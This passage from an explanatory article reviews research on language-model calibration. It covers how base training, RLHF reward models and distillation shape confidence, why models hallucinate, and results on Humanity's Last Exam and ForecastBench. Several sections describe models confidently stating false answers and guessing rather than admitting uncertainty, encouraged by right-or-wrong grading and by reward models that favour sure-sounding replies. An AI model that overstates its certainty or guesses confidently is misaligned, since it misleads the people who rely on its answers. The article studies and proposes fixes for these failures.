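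A model can plausibly make such an estimate for the capital of France, but usually not for a hard mathematics problem that it solves by chain of thought (writing out its reasoning before the answer). A model that could predict its answer without the reasoning would not need to write the reasoning out. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but gives no reason to expect it with chain of thought or after post-training that replaces log loss with another objective.

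### Fifty samples per question

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used school word problems, competition-level mathematics, trivia, and factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Each prompt included five solved examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or chain of thought. They used chain of thought only for mathematics. They sampled 50 replies to each question and ran more than 650 evaluations, covering both base models and instruction-tuned models, which developers have post-trained to follow requests.

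| Model | Style of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or phrase | Reliably calibrated |
| Base | Full sentence | Reliably calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Word, phrase or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Chain of thought | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on competition problems |

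The differences could be very large. When answering competition problems directly, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.03 or less in both styles, while the instruction-tuned version had errors of about 0.50 and 0.95. An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model is almost always certain and almost always wrong.

The underconfidence with chain of thought comes partly from how the experiment defines confidence. If a model reasons its way to the right answer in 60% of its samples on every problem and gives various wrong answers in the rest, its most common answer is always right, but its confidence in that answer is only 60%. Something like this happened on the school problems. The same base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, so the subject did not cause the underconfidence.

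Three versions of one model help separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The base model, Mistral-7B, was well calibrated. A version fine-tuned on example conversations, still with log loss, was more or less well calibrated too. A third version, trained further on people's preferences between answers using direct preference optimization, was much worse. The theory predicts this pattern, though the evidence comes from only one model. Kadavath and colleagues had also found poor calibration in a model trained on human preferences. Flattening all its probabilities by the same amount largely fixed the problem on three tests, so the model had kept most of the information about which answers were likely to be right.

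Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small trainable add-on and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. This doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on learned to do this well, and not otherwise. Most of the bad cases used chain of thought, so the result partly reflects the difference in calibration between answer styles. But when the smallest model answered in sentences, the add-on also predicted badly and the model was poorly calibrated, which the difference in style can't explain.

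### Separate subjects, and text that is wrong

The theory also applies to calibration across domains. The earlier example system gives every answer 80% confidence but gets 95% right in law and 65% right in chemistry. Its average log loss is 0.500, which would fall to 0.423 if its confidence were 95% in law and 65% in chemistry. A model can easily tell a law question from a chemistry question, so training should produce this simple improvement too. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model should be calibrated on several kinds of question at once if it can recognise each kind, and their results on four datasets suggest that it is.

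This applies only to questions that resemble the training text, and only if the text is right. Suppose 70% of the passages that discuss some old wives' tale repeat it as fact. A perfect predictor of text will also repeat it 70% of the time, which matches what people write but gives 70% confidence to something false. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on it in their largest models, but the options given to those models included the correct answer.

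### Accuracy without better calibration

Among base models that answered directly, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, which is the most important result for the wider dispute. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

This supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, because an optimization process removed an error that it penalised, although nobody had asked for calibrated answers. But the scoring rule seems to have caused this, and greater capability brought no further improvement that these tests could detect. The finding shows that weak models can be well calibrated too, so good calibration in a strong model need not come from its capability. It doesn't show that capability never helps, because nearly all these models already had small errors, which left little room for improvement.

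An overconfident model's calibration error can fall simply because the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always certain has a calibration error of 0.6 if it is right 40% of the time and 0.1 if it is right 90% of the time, although its confidence hasn't changed. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error in overconfident models beyond this effect. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models of different sizes, when stating their confidence in words or numbers, all had a median confidence between 80% and 100%. The larger models had lower calibration errors only because their accuracy was closer to that level.

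The same explanation may not cover the improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues found, since they used token probabilities rather than stated confidence. Their models had to link each option to its letter and assign the option's probability to that letter. Small models may have been bad at this, which would fit the large effect of changes in format. Grouping free answers by meaning doesn't require that skill. Kadavath and colleagues also found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration when they compared tasks rather than model sizes.

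Later work also suggests that the result depends on the measure. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) examines whether confidence stays stable when the wording changes. It found only a mild improvement with model size, and the trend varied with the method of reading confidence.

### Later tests of base models

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was better calibrated before post-training, and several papers from 2026 support this contrast between base and post-trained models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six pairs of models and found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised expected calibration error by 13.1%. Putting the question in a chat format added another 2.7%. *SupportCal* (2026) also found that base models were generally better calibrated.

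*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on trivia questions in three model families, using the average probability of the tokens in a reply as the measure of confidence. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, every kind of post-training made calibration worse. This is harder to reconcile with the Mistral comparison, in which fine-tuning on examples did little harm.

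Tan and colleagues then used base models to score the replies of their post-trained versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the calibration error on trivia from 0.17 to 0.03. But on three other sets of factual questions, the errors across the three families were between 0.16 and 0.32. These errors are a reason not to treat every probability from a base model as calibrated, but they don't refute Nakkiran and colleagues. The base models were scoring replies they hadn't written, and averaging over tokens inflates confidence in long replies. In "The capital of France is Rome", most of the words are easy to predict, so the average is high even if the model gives "Rome" a low probability.

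*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that the evidence for calibration by meaning comes from short answers, and extends the comparison to long scientific answers that require several steps of reasoning. Confidence based on meaning did better there than token probabilities. But token probabilities are a poor measure, so doing better than them does not establish calibration, and the theory does not guarantee it for answers of this kind.

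Researchers could test whether model size affects calibration by asking base models of many sizes, all trained by one developer on the same text, the same questions with and without lettered options. If calibration improved with size only when the models had to choose a lettered option, the format would probably explain the older result. The test should include models much larger than 72 billion parameters, but developers rarely release the base versions of their strongest systems.

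Testing the mechanism would take a different experiment. Researchers could make a base model overconfident, for example by fine-tuning it until it assigned 90% probability to answers that were right 60% of the time, and then resume ordinary training on text. If the theory is right, the model's calibration should recover quickly on questions where it can predict its own answers, and slowly or not at all on questions where it has to reason first.

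## What training for correct answers does to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and treated the probability the model gave each answer letter (A to D) as its confidence in that answer. These probabilities closely matched the model's accuracy before post-training, but matched it much less well afterwards.

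The base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The exam questions weren't the ones in the calibration test, but the two results together suggest that post-training changed GPT-4's calibration more than its knowledge.

A newer model can still be better calibrated than an older one. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. The two models differ in ability and probably in post-training, so the comparison can't show which difference improved calibration.

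### From forecasting answers to choosing them

During base training, the probability the model gives a token is a forecast, and log loss scores it as one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to write answers that earn high rewards. The probability of an answer is then just how often the model chooses it.

Suppose a model's evidence gives A a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. The model writes A with probability $q$ and earns one point for a right answer. Its expected reward is

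$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest when $q$ is 1. Log loss would be lowest when $q$ is 0.6. Enough training on this reward would therefore make the model write A every time, and a researcher who read $q$ as its confidence would find it certain of an answer that is right 60% of the time. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits the effect.

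This explanation fits the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which training on preferences harmed calibration much more than fine-tuning with log loss did. But it applies only to token probabilities and to confidence measured by repeated sampling. The confidence a model states need not match either, and how it changes depends on how it is handled in training.

### Rewards for sounding sure

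OpenAI post-trained GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores GPT-4's answers during training.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models prefer answers that claim high confidence. They took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer, and added random confidence scores out of 10, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher one, even if the answer was the worse of its pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much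 more often than without scores.

Reward model training data rarely includes explicit confidence scores, so the preference probably comes from something more general, such as people's liking for answers that sound confident.

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B against a reward model in two ways. In the ordinary version, the prompts never asked for confidence. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model scored the stated confidence along with the answer. They tested the resulting models on six sets of questions, with and without chain of thought, giving 12 comparisons with the model before this training.

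In their results for Llama3-8B, ordinary training mostly improved calibration, although they write that it made calibration worse. The expected calibration error fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons. When the reward model scored stated confidence, the error usually rose, again in 9 of the 12. On commonsense questions with chain of thought, for example, it rose from 0.193 to 0.265, although accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

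Part of the improvement in calibration from ordinary training comes from higher accuracy rather than better confidence estimates. On school mathematics problems with chain of thought, the calibration error fell by 18 points, from 0.437 to 0.257, while accuracy rose by 19 points, from 55% to 74%. The model's confidence stayed about the same.

Leng and colleagues propose two fixes. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The other removes the stated confidence before the reward model sees the answer, and then adjusts the score. If $r$ is the answer's score, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence, the final reward is

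$$r + 2(r-\bar{r})(s-0.5).$$

If the average score is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 receives a reward of 1.9 when the model stated 90% confidence and 1.1 when it stated 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 receives 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%.

On commonsense questions without chain of thought, the second fix gave a calibration error of 0.046, compared with 0.173 after ordinary training, and accuracy was about 77% either way. The fix corrected the general level of confidence but added almost no resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 58% of the time with or without the fix, counting ties as half.

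This reward isn't a proper scoring rule either. It is linear in $s$, so a model does best by stating 100% if it expects an above-average score and 0% if it expects a below-average one. Longer training could push the model towards these extremes.

### Why a calibrated base model makes things up

Language models often state falsehoods in a confident tone, a failure researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each reply looked certain, but their disagreement showed that the model had little reliable information about the date.

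They argue that such errors begin in base training, and that good calibration makes them unavoidable there. Suppose the training text contains many correct statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of these statements are about people whose birthday it gives only once. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements would be about people whose birthday the text never gave. If questions to a base model follow the same frequencies, the model will have no information for about one in five. Names don't reveal birthdays, so its chance of guessing right on these questions is 1 in 365. It will usually guess anyway, because it imitates text in which people mostly give dates.

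Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this. If $s$ is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, and $N$ is the total number of statements, then with at least 99% probability the model's error rate on birthdays is at least

$$s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements it assigns more than a certain probability and how often those statements occur in real text. Base training should make $\delta$ small, since it tends to remove miscalibration that a simple rescaling would fix. With 100 million statements, a 20% share of facts that appear once and a $\delta$ of zero, the error rate is at least 18%.

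A model can be well calibrated and still write a wrong birthday of this kind. If it gives each date a probability of 1 in 365 and then writes one of them, it will be right once in 365 times, as its probabilities imply. But the reader sees only the date and can't tell how low a probability the model gave it.

Models that don't have to imitate text can avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its $\delta$ must be large because its output doesn't resemble real text. Calibration and honesty are still compatible, because $\delta$ concerns how closely a model matches its training text, and a system with a large $\delta$ can still be perfectly calibrated about whether its own answers are right.

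Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, although the answer is not arbitrary. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues also argue that it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so it beats saying "I don't know". They prove that declining to answer is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the possible answers.

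Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that always guesses gets about 64 right and 36 wrong. The model that says "I don't know" instead gets 60 right and none wrong, but ranks lower on a benchmark that counts only correct answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want to do well on those benchmarks have a reason to train models to guess.

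They propose putting a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$, as in the earlier example of a model that may decline. With a target of 90%, each mistake loses nine points, so the guesser's score falls to −260 while the other model's stays at 60. Testers could also vary the target from question to question, so that a model would need to estimate its chances well across the whole scale.

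Right-or-wrong grading explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. It ignores stated confidence, so a model can become more or less confident without affecting its grade. A consistent rise in confidence needs another cause, such as a reward model that scores assured answers higher. Kalai and colleagues also argue only from incentives, and report no experiment showing that changing the grading changes how a model behaves.

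### Certainty copied from a teacher

Developers also train models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. In the on-policy form, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher can be the same model with extra help, such as a worked solution, in which case the student learns to solve problems without the help it previously needed.

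If the answer ends with a statement of confidence, the student learns to imitate that too, which causes problems. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the teacher to someone taking an open-book exam and the student to someone taking it with the book closed. The teacher can see the solution, so it has good reason to be almost certain. The student learns to express the same certainty, but it won't have the solution when people use it.

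This bias arises because developers choose information that helps the teacher. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the help raises the teacher's chance of success above the student's, the confidence passed on will on average be too high for the student. Extra information alone wouldn't cause the bias. Suppose the student is right 60% of the time and the teacher sees only whether each attempt was right. The teacher would be certain of success in 60% of cases and certain of failure in the rest, so a student that learned the average would learn 60%. The teacher may also copy the confidence score attached to the solution it sees, which was originally close to 100%.

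Their fix changes the confidence number that the student learns to imitate. For each training problem, the student makes several attempts and a checker marks them. If 3 of 8 attempts are right, 0.375 replaces the confidence stated in the student's answer and in the material the teacher sees. The reasoning in the answer is unchanged. With only one attempt per problem, the number would always be 0 or 1. In their tests, the model stayed overconfident with one attempt, but eight were enough to correct this.

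Zhang and colleagues tested this with chemistry questions on Qwen3-8B, which had already been through ordinary post-training. They used two distillation methods. SDFT shows the teacher an expert demonstration, and SDPO shows it feedback or a successful attempt by the student.

| Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 |
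| After SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 |
| After SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 |
| After SDFT with the fix | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 |
| After SDPO with the fix | 80.3% | 77.0% | −3.3 |

The paper's table shows that distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 58.7 points to 48.1 or 12.9, although the text claims that it widened the gap and made overconfidence worse. The gap shrank in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two subjects and both methods. Mean confidence rose in all eight, but accuracy rose more.

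A fairer reading is that distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, but widened it by raising confidence. If Qwen3-8B's confidence had stayed at 89.7%, the accuracy gains from SDFT would have cut the gap to 40.6 points, but the rise in confidence added back 7.5 points. With SDPO, the rise in confidence added back 3.8 points.

The damage is easier to see when the student's accuracy doesn't improve much. Zhang and colleagues also used SDFT to train models on one subject and tested them on the other. Calibration error rose in all four cases, though in some only slightly. It rose most for Olmo-3-7B when it was trained to use software tools and tested on chemistry questions. The model's accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9%, its mean confidence rose from 83% to 90%, and its calibration error rose from 0.492 to 0.574.

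Distillation can also remove differences in a model's confidence across answers. When Qwen3-8B learned to use tools by SDFT, its average confidence rose above 99%. The share of pairs in which a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, because nearly every answer now received the same confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed, so that measure alone would not have shown the loss. However, this share of pairs rose in two of the four combinations of model and subject.

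Larger models had the same problem. After SDFT, versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters all had mean confidence close to 100%, although the larger ones were right more often.

### When rewards improve confidence

Training for correct answers doesn't always worsen calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) reports that models trained to reason at length state better-calibrated confidence than comparable models without that training. This is plausible because working through a problem can reveal a failed check or a disagreement between two methods, which gives the model evidence about its answer that it wouldn't have if it answered immediately. The result is compatible with the finding that base models using chain of thought are poorly calibrated, because that finding concerned how often sampled answers agreed, while this one concerns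 the number a model states after reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues report similar evidence, although they don't emphasise it. In one comparison, they trained models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, using ordinary rewards and no penalty for misplaced confidence. Calibration error fell in all four combinations of model and subject. Greater accuracy could explain that, as it did for Llama3-8B. But when right answers were paired with wrong ones, the right answer also received strictly higher confidence more often after training in all four combinations. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions, the share of pairs where this happened rose from 31% to 52%. Greater accuracy alone doesn't produce this change, since a model that always states 100% confidence would score zero however often it was right.

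A developer can also reward calibration directly. Damani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a method called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer. If a model states confidence $q$ in an answer that has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right].$$

The bracketed term is smallest when $q = p$, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so a model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting the probability that it is right.

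The reward for accuracy is essential. If the reward were only a Brier score, a model that honestly stated 60% confidence in its best answer would lose 0.24 points on average. It would lose no points if it instead gave an answer it knew to be wrong and stated 0% confidence.

If the penalty were log loss instead of the Brier score, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.673, or −0.073 points, so a deliberately wrong answer, which earns exactly zero, would again be better. The Brier version avoids this because its expected score, $p^2$, is never below zero.

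### Whether calibration costs accuracy

In theory, then, RLCR doesn't force a model to give up accuracy for calibration, and Damani and colleagues report that it improved calibration in their experiments without reducing accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues argue that penalties for overconfidence impose a "capability tax" by making models too cautious. When they ran RLCR, it was 3.8 to 8.7 points less accurate than GRPO in all four combinations of model and subject.

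They were testing RLCR as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to find the settings that suited it best. In their results, accuracy after RLCR was also lower only than accuracy after other training, not than accuracy before training. On chemistry questions, RLCR raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 65.8%, and GRPO raised it to 74.5%.

The loss could still be real, because a reward can slow learning even if it leaves the best possible policy unchanged. Suppose a model improves its chance on a hard problem from 10% to 11%. The ordinary reward rises by 0.01, but $p^2$ rises by only 0.0021. An honest model that starts out failing most problems might therefore receive a weaker signal from RLCR early in training. Above 50%, $p^2$ rises faster than the ordinary reward. If this explains the difference, researchers should find that the difference shrinks with longer training or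 easier problems at the start.

The figures for Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions also show what RLCR achieved in return. The Brier score depends on both accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates, so the last column gives the Brier skill score calculated from these figures, relative to a baseline that always states the model's overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier skill score |
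|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.5% | 0.184 | 0.03 |
| RLCR | 65.8% | 0.152 | 0.32 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 0.177 | −0.13 |
| SDPO with success rates as confidence | 80.3% | 0.134 | 0.15 |

By this measure, RLCR produced the most informative confidence of the four. A user would have done better to ignore SDPO's confidence and assume that every answer had about an 81% chance of being right, which is the model's overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues favour a ranking measure that counts ties as failures, and on that measure their own method scores 0.669 and RLCR scores 0.546. Their method also has a better Brier score than RLCR, mostly because the model trained with it is right more often.

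Methods other than RLCR have improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. Replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate changed accuracy after SDPO by −0.3, +4.7, +1.0 and −0.4 points in the four combinations. With Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward, models kept about the same accuracy on commonsense questions and did roughly as well as before in general conversation.

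Poor calibration in these models is better explained by what their training encouraged than by a necessary trade-off with capability. Post-training made GPT-4's probabilities worse calibrated without raising its scores on multiple-choice exams, and small changes to what training rewarded, or to what the student model copied, improved other models' calibration at similar accuracy. Right-or-wrong rewards encourage a model to choose the likeliest answer, reward models favor answers that sound confident, and distillation trains a student to resemble a teacher that has seen the solution.

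The fix doesn't always carry over from one task to another. When Zhang and colleagues used SDFT with their fix to train Qwen3-8B on tool use, its calibration error on chemistry questions was 0.358, compared with 0.599 without the fix. They take this as a sign that the model learned a general skill. But training on chemistry with the fix did little for calibration on tool use, where the model was right 65% of the time and its average confidence was still 95%.

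## How well calibrated the strongest systems are

The training experiments mostly used models small enough to retrain many times. Evidence about the strongest systems comes from public tests in which models either answer hard questions with known answers or estimate the probability of future events. More capable models do better on both, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from better judgement about when they are likely to be right.

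### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of very difficult questions in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the finished version has 2,500 questions. Testers ask each model for an answer and its confidence in it.

Scale Labs' public leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models by accuracy and also gives a calibration error for most of them. This measure is similar to expected calibration error, but it squares each group's gap between confidence and accuracy before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. If a model's confidence is 10 points too high on half of its answers and 50 points too high on the rest, its expected calibration error is 30 points and its leaderboard calibration error is about 36.

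When the exam first appeared, models got less than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points. Ten entries from the leaderboard show how results have changed since.

| Model | On the leaderboard by | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | February 2026 | 4.4% | 80 | 84 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | February 2026 | 5.7% | 83 | 89 |
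| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 8.3% | 79 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | February 2026 | 24.4% | 67 | 91 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 83 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | May 2026 | 40.6% | 50 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 82 |
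| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97 |

The more accurate models have much lower calibration errors. A model's calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, so its average confidence can't be higher than the sum of its accuracy and its calibration error. That sum, shown in the last column, is about as high for the best models as for the worst, which suggests that the better models have lower errors simply because they are right more often.

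The same is true of the whole leaderboard. In November 2026 it had 53 entries with a calibration error. The 22 with accuracy below 10% got 6% of the questions right on average and had an average error of 80 points. The 11 with accuracy above 30% averaged 41% right, with an average error of 45 points. The second group's accuracy was 35 points higher and its error 35 points lower, which is what would happen if every model gave about 86% confidence for every answer. Some of the newer models may be less confident than that, because accuracy plus calibration error gives only an upper limit on average confidence.

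Models with the same accuracy can have very different calibration errors. The entry in second place got 46.5% right with an error of 20 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46.4% right with an error of 51. Another entry got only 20.3% right, but its error of 34 points was lower than the 39 points of the most accurate entry, which got 54.8% right. The leaderboard includes no explanation for these differences, but they suggest that capability alone doesn't determine calibration, and they fit the evidence that calibration depends on what developers reward in post-training.

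### How the exam exaggerates overconfidence

The people who built the exam wanted questions that models couldn't answer. A short-answer question went to human review only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. According to Scale Labs, about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this screening.

This filter would make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose such a model answers 1,000 candidate questions, each with 90% confidence, and gets 100 of them wrong. If the exam consists of those 100 questions, the model will have a confidence of 90%, an accuracy of zero and a calibration error of 90 percentage points.

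The bias is strongest for the models used for filtering and for others that make the same mistakes. A newer model that can answer some of the questions will look less overconfident, even if it is no better at judging its own answers. The filter therefore exaggerates both the overconfidence of the early models and the improvement since. It can't easily explain the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the entry just above it, because both were tested on the same questions and got almost the same number right.

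Someone who knows that an exam contains only questions that people like them got wrong should be less confident than usual in every answer, which would partly correct for the filter. A model that recognised the exam could do the same, but its lower error would be weak evidence of good calibration on ordinary questions.

Mistakes in the answer key create a similar bias. If 10% of a key is wrong, a model that answers everything correctly with complete confidence will have a calibration error of about 10 percentage points. In 2025 an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong, according to the exam's Wikipedia article. The exam's creators partly replicated this finding. The Center for AI Safety, which built the exam with Scale AI, now maintains a version called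 HLE-Rolling that it updates as people report errors.

### Different questions about confidence

A model's calibration also depends on how researchers measure its confidence. Before three open models answered each question, Yang and colleagues asked them how likely they were to answer it correctly. In one version, the model stated a probability. In another, the researchers asked it to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it could answer correctly, and used the probability it assigned to "Yes". They compared both measures with the model's success rate over 100 attempts.

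One of their datasets was a checked version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard. The table gives the mean squared difference between confidence and success rate, and the score the researchers calculated for random confidence numbers.

| Model | Stated probability | Probability of "Yes" | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.274 | 0.042 | 0.313 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.467 | 0.601 | 0.311 |
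| gpt-oss-20b | 0.189 | 0.600 | 0.301 |

gpt-oss-20b is the best calibrated of the three models when judged by stated probabilities, but it is far worse than Olmo and about as bad as Qwen3-8B when judged by the probability of "Yes". Qwen3-8B does worse than random numbers on both measures.

Calibration also varied between subjects. The stated probabilities of gpt-oss-20b had a squared error of 0.019 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but 0.189 on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts. Yang and colleagues then corrected them with isotonic regression, which replaces each stated probability with the success rate on training questions with similar stated probabilities, without changing their order. This reduced the error on SimpleQA to 0.022 but raised the error on MATH-500 slightly, also to 0.022. The model's confidence therefore needed a very large correction on obscure facts but none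 in mathematics, a difference that a score averaged over both would hide.

Scoring confidence against single answers rather than against the model's success rate adds the variance of correctness to the Brier score, as in the earlier example of a model that solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the stated probabilities of gpt-oss-20b score 0.107 against its success rates. The average variance, calculated from the paper's random baseline, is about 0.094. The same probabilities would therefore score about 0.20 against single answers, and almost half of that would come from chance in which answer the model wrote. Measures that compare averages over large groups, such as the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, are less affected because this chance variation mostly cancels out.

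Other tests of factual knowledge don't measure calibration, although people sometimes treat them as if they did. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero when the model declines. This rewards a model for answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%, but doesn't distinguish an answer given with 55% confidence from one given with 99%. Error and refusal rates don't measure calibration either, because a model that declines every question makes no errors but gives no probabilities to check.

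### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions avoid the exam's filtering problem. Nobody can select the questions that models get wrong, because nobody knows the answers yet.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates others automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Because forecasters often answer different questions, it adjusts their Brier scores for question difficulty.

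In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117 and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017. The institute expected models to catch up in November 2026 if the trend continued (95% interval: January 2026 to November 2027).

By July 2026, several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI came closest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures are 14% to 16%. None of these results shows that the superforecasters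 are better, but that doesn't prove the systems are equally accurate. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from 2024. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the AI systems answer different questions from the humans, and that an AI system may eventually pass the human score by chance because there are new entries every two weeks. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the institute also concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

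Even if the comparison is fair, it doesn't show how much calibration improved, because a Brier score combines calibration with resolution. The improvement of 0.015 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Grok 4.20 could have come entirely from either one. For example, in Murphy's decomposition, probabilities that are always 12 percentage points too high or too low add about 0.015 to the score, so correcting them would produce the whole gain.

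### Copying the market

Market prices make the scores on some questions even harder to interpret. If events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time, a system that copies the price will be well calibrated and have the market's resolution, even if it knows nothing that the traders don't.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entries with the market prices they had been given. By 11 August 2026, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had scored worse than the price. None had clearly beaten the price after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

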